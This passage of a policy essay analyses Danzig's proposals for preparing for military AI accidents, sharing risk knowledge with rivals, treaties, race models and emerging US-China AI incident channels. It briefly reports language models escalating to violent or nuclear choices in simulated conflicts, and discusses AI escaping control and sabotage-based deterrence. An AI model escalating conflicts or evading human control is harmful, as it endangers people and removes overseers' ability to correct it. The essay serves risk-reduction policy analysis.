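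Jackson gives more practical detail about recovery, though he writes mainly about the civilian economy. He starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly. Jackson divides the work among individuals, companies, infrastructure operators and governments. For example, he proposes a channel for the public to report misbehaving AI.

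Danzig also argues that preparing for accidents can give a country a competitive advantage. In his example, a country that obtains advanced AI second, but has 5 percent lower costs from accidents and disruption, eventually overtakes the first. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year, and accidents and disruption cost the leader 95. The leader gains 5, while the follower, with costs of 90.25, gains 9.75. If the leader's costs were only 10, the same 5 percent saving would barely matter. His argument is therefore strongest if AI turns out to be very disruptive, and nobody yet knows whether it will.

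### Setting a budget without knowing the risk

Danzig says nobody can estimate the risk, which raises the question of how to decide what to spend on it. Insurers face the same difficulty. Jackson recalls fears after the attacks of September 11, 2001 that insurers would stop covering terrorism because they could not predict the type or scale of future attacks, and he sees similar uncertainty about AI. Unlike an insurer, a military that uses these technologies cannot refuse the risk. The Pentagon already spends heavily on preparing for a war with China without knowing how likely one is.

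Planners can often decide whether a safeguard is worth its cost without a full estimate of the risk. Suppose a manual backup costs $10 million a year and would prevent $1 billion of harm in a major failure. It pays for itself if the yearly chance of such a failure is above 1 percent, so officials need to judge only whether the chance is higher or lower than that, though for very rare disasters even this may be a guess. A backup that works against many causes of failure is more likely to be worth its cost.

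This reasoning can justify particular purchases, but it cannot determine how much to divert from preparing for attack. Danzig asks only for "some", and the military could begin with exercise time, which would take few resources and produce useful measurements. If crews take two days to restore a service that a fleet can do without for only six hours, the Navy has a reason to spend more on a backup for it, even if it cannot estimate how likely the failure is.

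## Sharing knowledge of risks and making agreements with allies and rivals

Danzig calls working with opponents the most demanding of his tasks. It requires the United States to help countries it is arming against, which he justifies by self-interest. In his CNAS summary, he warns that pathogens, AI systems, computer viruses and radiation that others release by accident "could become as much our problem as theirs". Only the people who run a badly sealed laboratory abroad can fix it, and the United States benefits if they do.

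In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat until 1992. The outbreak stayed local because anthrax rarely passes from person to person. Influenza does spread between people, and the virus behind the 1977–78 epidemic probably came from a research laboratory, according to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023).

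Allies are easier to work with than rivals, but they also need to hear about faults. In 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew. The Pentagon is now building Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a command network that links American forces with key allies and uses AI to sort incoming information. An error in it could mislead commanders in several countries. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that the US Government Accountability Office recommended in 2025 that the Pentagon set up a way to share lessons from the project.

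### Five instruments

Danzig's summary names five instruments of cooperation without working out their details. Of the precedents below, only hotlines and inspections are his.

**Agreed reporting systems** would commit each country to tell the others what had failed and how it might affect them. A country that reports an accident exposes a weakness, and perhaps a secret program, to a rival that may not believe the report. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, which the Soviet Union had admitted only after Swedish monitors detected the radiation. The convention requires countries to report reactor accidents that could affect other countries, but reporting nuclear weapons accidents is voluntary. A similar exemption for military AI would exclude most of what Danzig wants countries to report.

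**Shared controls** could mean giving a rival the idea for a safeguard, or operating one jointly. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) mentions shared safety technologies among Cold War measures. One example is the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without a code. In 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described such American safeguards in a public speech, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would adopt its own. Sharing the details of a lock can help a thief defeat it, and making a rival's weapons safer may also make them more dependable in war.

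**Common contingency plans** would specify who calls whom after an accident, and what each side will do or not do in the first hours. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. They also agreed that the weapon's owner would make every effort to render it harmless, and that urgent messages would go over the hotline, which Danzig himself cites as a precedent. Such a plan is dangerous because an opponent would know how a government will behave while it is still confused.

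**Norms** require only that countries promise each other how they will behave. In 2014 the American and Chinese navies, among others, adopted a voluntary code for unplanned encounters at sea. The code gives ships common signals and discourages actions such as aiming guns at each other. A country that keeps its promise may give up an option that its rival still uses.

**Treaties** bind each party to limits and often give the others access to check compliance. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors enforced the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Inspections, which are also on Danzig's list, can reveal secrets, and a party that cheats on a treaty without being caught gains an advantage over one that complies.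 The United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it.

### How far the Cold War is a guide

Danzig concedes that nuclear arms control required laborious negotiation and extensive verification, and that its results were imperfect, but he told Breaking Defense that it made the world safer on balance. His best evidence is that there are nine nuclear powers instead of the dozens that many experts expected in the 1960s. In 1963, President Kennedy feared there would be 15 to 25 by the 1970s, which is a lower estimate but still well above nine.

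Treaties are only one reason so few countries have nuclear weapons. Making bomb fuel is slow and expensive, and the superpowers protected some countries and threatened others. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that most states know how far behind they are, and prefer the civilian nuclear technology they receive under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a race they would lose. This history is little evidence that hotlines or accident reports work, because their successes would be wars that did not happen. The small number of nuclear-armed countries also doesn't fit well with Danzig's claim that proliferation almost always closely follows innovation. Nuclear weapons may be an exception, in which case they are a poor model for AI.

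Sverdlovsk is evidence that agreements can fail. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret program despite having joined it.

Danzig thinks AI is harder to contain than nuclear weapons. AI can copy itself and change its own code. Commanders also already depend on computers for the information they use to decide whether to fire weapons, so a military cannot lock this software away for decades as it can its warheads.

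Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, add that private companies lead AI development, that AI needs less physical infrastructure than nuclear weapons, and that it may change faster than diplomats can negotiate. The first American plan for international control of nuclear weapons, the Baruch Plan of 1946, failed, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came 22 years later, in 1968. Negotiators are unlikely to have that long to reach an agreement on AI.

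These differences are mainly a problem for treaties that limit what countries may build. A warning that a program has escaped is still useful, even if nobody can count the programs that remain.

### Openness and verification

A rival might use shared information to find weaknesses or improve its own weapons. Danzig implicitly addresses this concern through what he wants to share. He told Breaking Defense that competitors should plan together so that both understand "here are the risks of a mistake". Some of that knowledge would teach a rival to be careful with a technology but give it little help in building it. For example, Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national decision-makers in simulated conflicts. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found similar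 dangers.

Reporting a fault in a system that is in service is riskier, because an enemy can exploit the fault until the owner repairs it. A country could send the warning at once and hold back the technical details until the fault is repaired. This works less well if the people in danger need those details to protect themselves.

The difficulty of checking compliance is a stronger objection. Nuclear inspectors measure physical things, and experts on both sides can agree on what a neutron reading means. Fujimoto and Benz say that AI has no equivalent. Researchers are trying to explain how neural networks work internally, but their methods do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, conclude that an unverified treaty to halt dangerous AI work would be "toothless", since each side would continue its own work for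 fear that the other was doing so secretly.

That argument is convincing for limits on development, but much less so for reporting. If a rival promises to report its accidents and then hides one, the United States is usually no worse off than without the promise, as long as it has not relaxed its own monitoring. False reports are a bigger problem, because a government could use one to pass off an attack as an accident. Fujimoto and Benz themselves think it may be too early for AI arms control, and point to confidence-building measures, which make rivals less likely to misread each other without requiring them to agree to limits.

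### Two models of a technology race

Governments may also use a technology sooner or more widely once it is safer. If a shared repair cuts a system's chance of failure from 10 percent to 5 percent per mission, but the military then flies 300 missions instead of 100, the expected number of failures rises from 10 to 15. The repair reduces total harm only if the number of missions less than doubles.

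In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) formally model two states that must decide whether to deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. They find that if neither state is deploying the riskiest versions, making those versions safer can do less good than expected or even raise the total risk, because a state may start using what it had avoided. This is a reason not to share safety knowledge in some cases, but a weak one where militaries already use the dangerous system, because sharing a fix then mostly removes an existing risk.

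The model also shows that helping a rival catch up can raise or lower the shared risk. A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, avoids the risky technology until it catches up, so helping it adds to the danger. A very hostile laggard that is fairly close behind will cut corners to win, and the risk falls if it catches up. Danzig thinks followers in AI close gaps quickly. If he is right, and relations are bad enough, some American secrecy may be keeping a rival in the position where it is most reckless. But hostility can't be measured directly, and helping a less hostile rival catch up would increase the risk.

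In a model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, two states race to develop a technology, and spending more on safety makes a state less likely to win. The winner deploys the technology, and if its precautions fail, the disaster harms both states equally. Whether the rivals should know each other's capabilities depends on how likely a small lead is to decide the race. If luck matters a great deal, both states stay careful because neglecting safety gains them little. But two states that learn they are close will both sacrifice safety if a small lead is nearly always enough to win. Openness can also help, because states that discover a wide gap compete less.

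Openness about capabilities is safer than secrecy unless the race is highly decisive. In one worked case, with very hostile states and capabilities ranging from 0 to 1.44, secrecy becomes safer once a performance lead of 0.1 gives about a 65 percent chance of winning.

The race to build intercontinental missiles supports the idea that secrecy can start an unnecessary race. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, but by 1961 the United States had 40 of these missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. The United States still went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965, so ignorance cannot have been the only cause of the buildup.

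None of this directly tests Danzig's proposal. Emery-Xu and colleagues vary what states know about capabilities, but assume that each state knows exactly how much risk it takes when it chooses a level of safety. Danzig assumes instead that nobody can estimate the risk, and he wants rivals to tell each other about dangers the others have missed. Accident reports can also reveal capabilities, and the model gives states in a close race a reason to limit what they reveal about capabilities in those reports.

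One extension of the model supports Danzig more directly. If the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, both states tend to invest less in safety, because each bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness. In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest encouraging the more capable side to be careful, for example by sharing safety knowledge with it. Danzig mostly worries about less careful followers, but a leader may need help too. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own.

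### Sabotage as an alternative

Hendrycks and colleagues quote Danzig's line that "superiority is not synonymous with security", but they rely much more on deterrence than he does. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, countries would threaten to disrupt any rival project that might achieve dominance or escape control. They could begin with spying and covert tampering, escalate to overt cyberattacks on data centers and, as a last resort, bomb the centers. A government that expected this would not start the project.

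Danzig's argument that deterrence cannot prevent accidents applies only partly here. Governments choose to begin reckless projects, and a threat can change that choice, but it cannot prevent an error in a project that everyone considers acceptable.

The threat would also undermine the reporting that Danzig wants. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that the results of AI training are hard to predict even without interference, which helps saboteurs avoid detection. A laboratory whose model misbehaved would have to wonder whether a rival had caused it. A government would be foolish to report that it had nearly lost control of an AI system if the likely response was an attack on its data centers.

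In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a major project. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States risking nuclear war over activity that looks harmless, though either might take that risk if the other's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. They recommend that the United States work on AI safety alone and with others.

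The two approaches overlap. To keep sabotage from turning into war, Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to explain in advance how they would escalate and to allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site complies. They also mention joint off-switches, which would be the fullest form of shared control. However, their plan is mainly about large AI projects and would do little to address a faulty missile battery.

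*The Manhattan Trap* supports cooperation. In it, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if the other does, but would rather race than be left behind. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would race whatever the other did. If Katzke and Futerman are right, countries need confidence in each other more than they need punishments for racing.

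Verifying that a rival is not building a dangerous technology can remove the reason to race for it. In one of their examples, American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they do not. If they consider a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, they will race. If inspections reduced the 20 percent to 5 percent, they would not.

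Katzke and Futerman think such inspections could work because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. Most of the AI that concerns Danzig is harder to distinguish from civilian AI, because defense contractors are adapting commercial models for military use and an inspector could not easily tell from a model alone how an army uses it. The case for a verifiable treaty is therefore stronger for superintelligence than for ordinary military software.

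### What exists in December 2026

Norms are the most developed of the five instruments. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement applies only to nuclear weapons and has no means of verification. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would respect such a limit, and mention the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch.

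In 2023, the United States launched a broader political declaration on military AI. It promotes much of Danzig's advice about design, including safeguards such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia, the rivals who worry Danzig most, had not.

New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. It never covered AI, but its expiry weakens the tradition of arms control treaties that Danzig wanted to extend.

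During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The channel would be a reporting system in Danzig's sense. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that it would carry rapid warnings of serious incidents, and that the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment. The governments also plan to exchange good practices for testing models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). This exchange could become a modest form of shared controls.

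A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without an agreed alert threshold, each government can decide that its own accident was not serious enough to report.

The announcements also leave open whether the new channel covers military accidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry separately said the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, but calls the Chinese statement "light on details". The memorandum could become a common contingency plan. But if an American military AI model accidentally broke into a Chinese port's computers, officials might not know which channel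 to use, or might each expect someone else to call. The two governments could test for these problems with a drill in which one reports an invented military accident and both time how long the message takes to reach someone authorized to answer.
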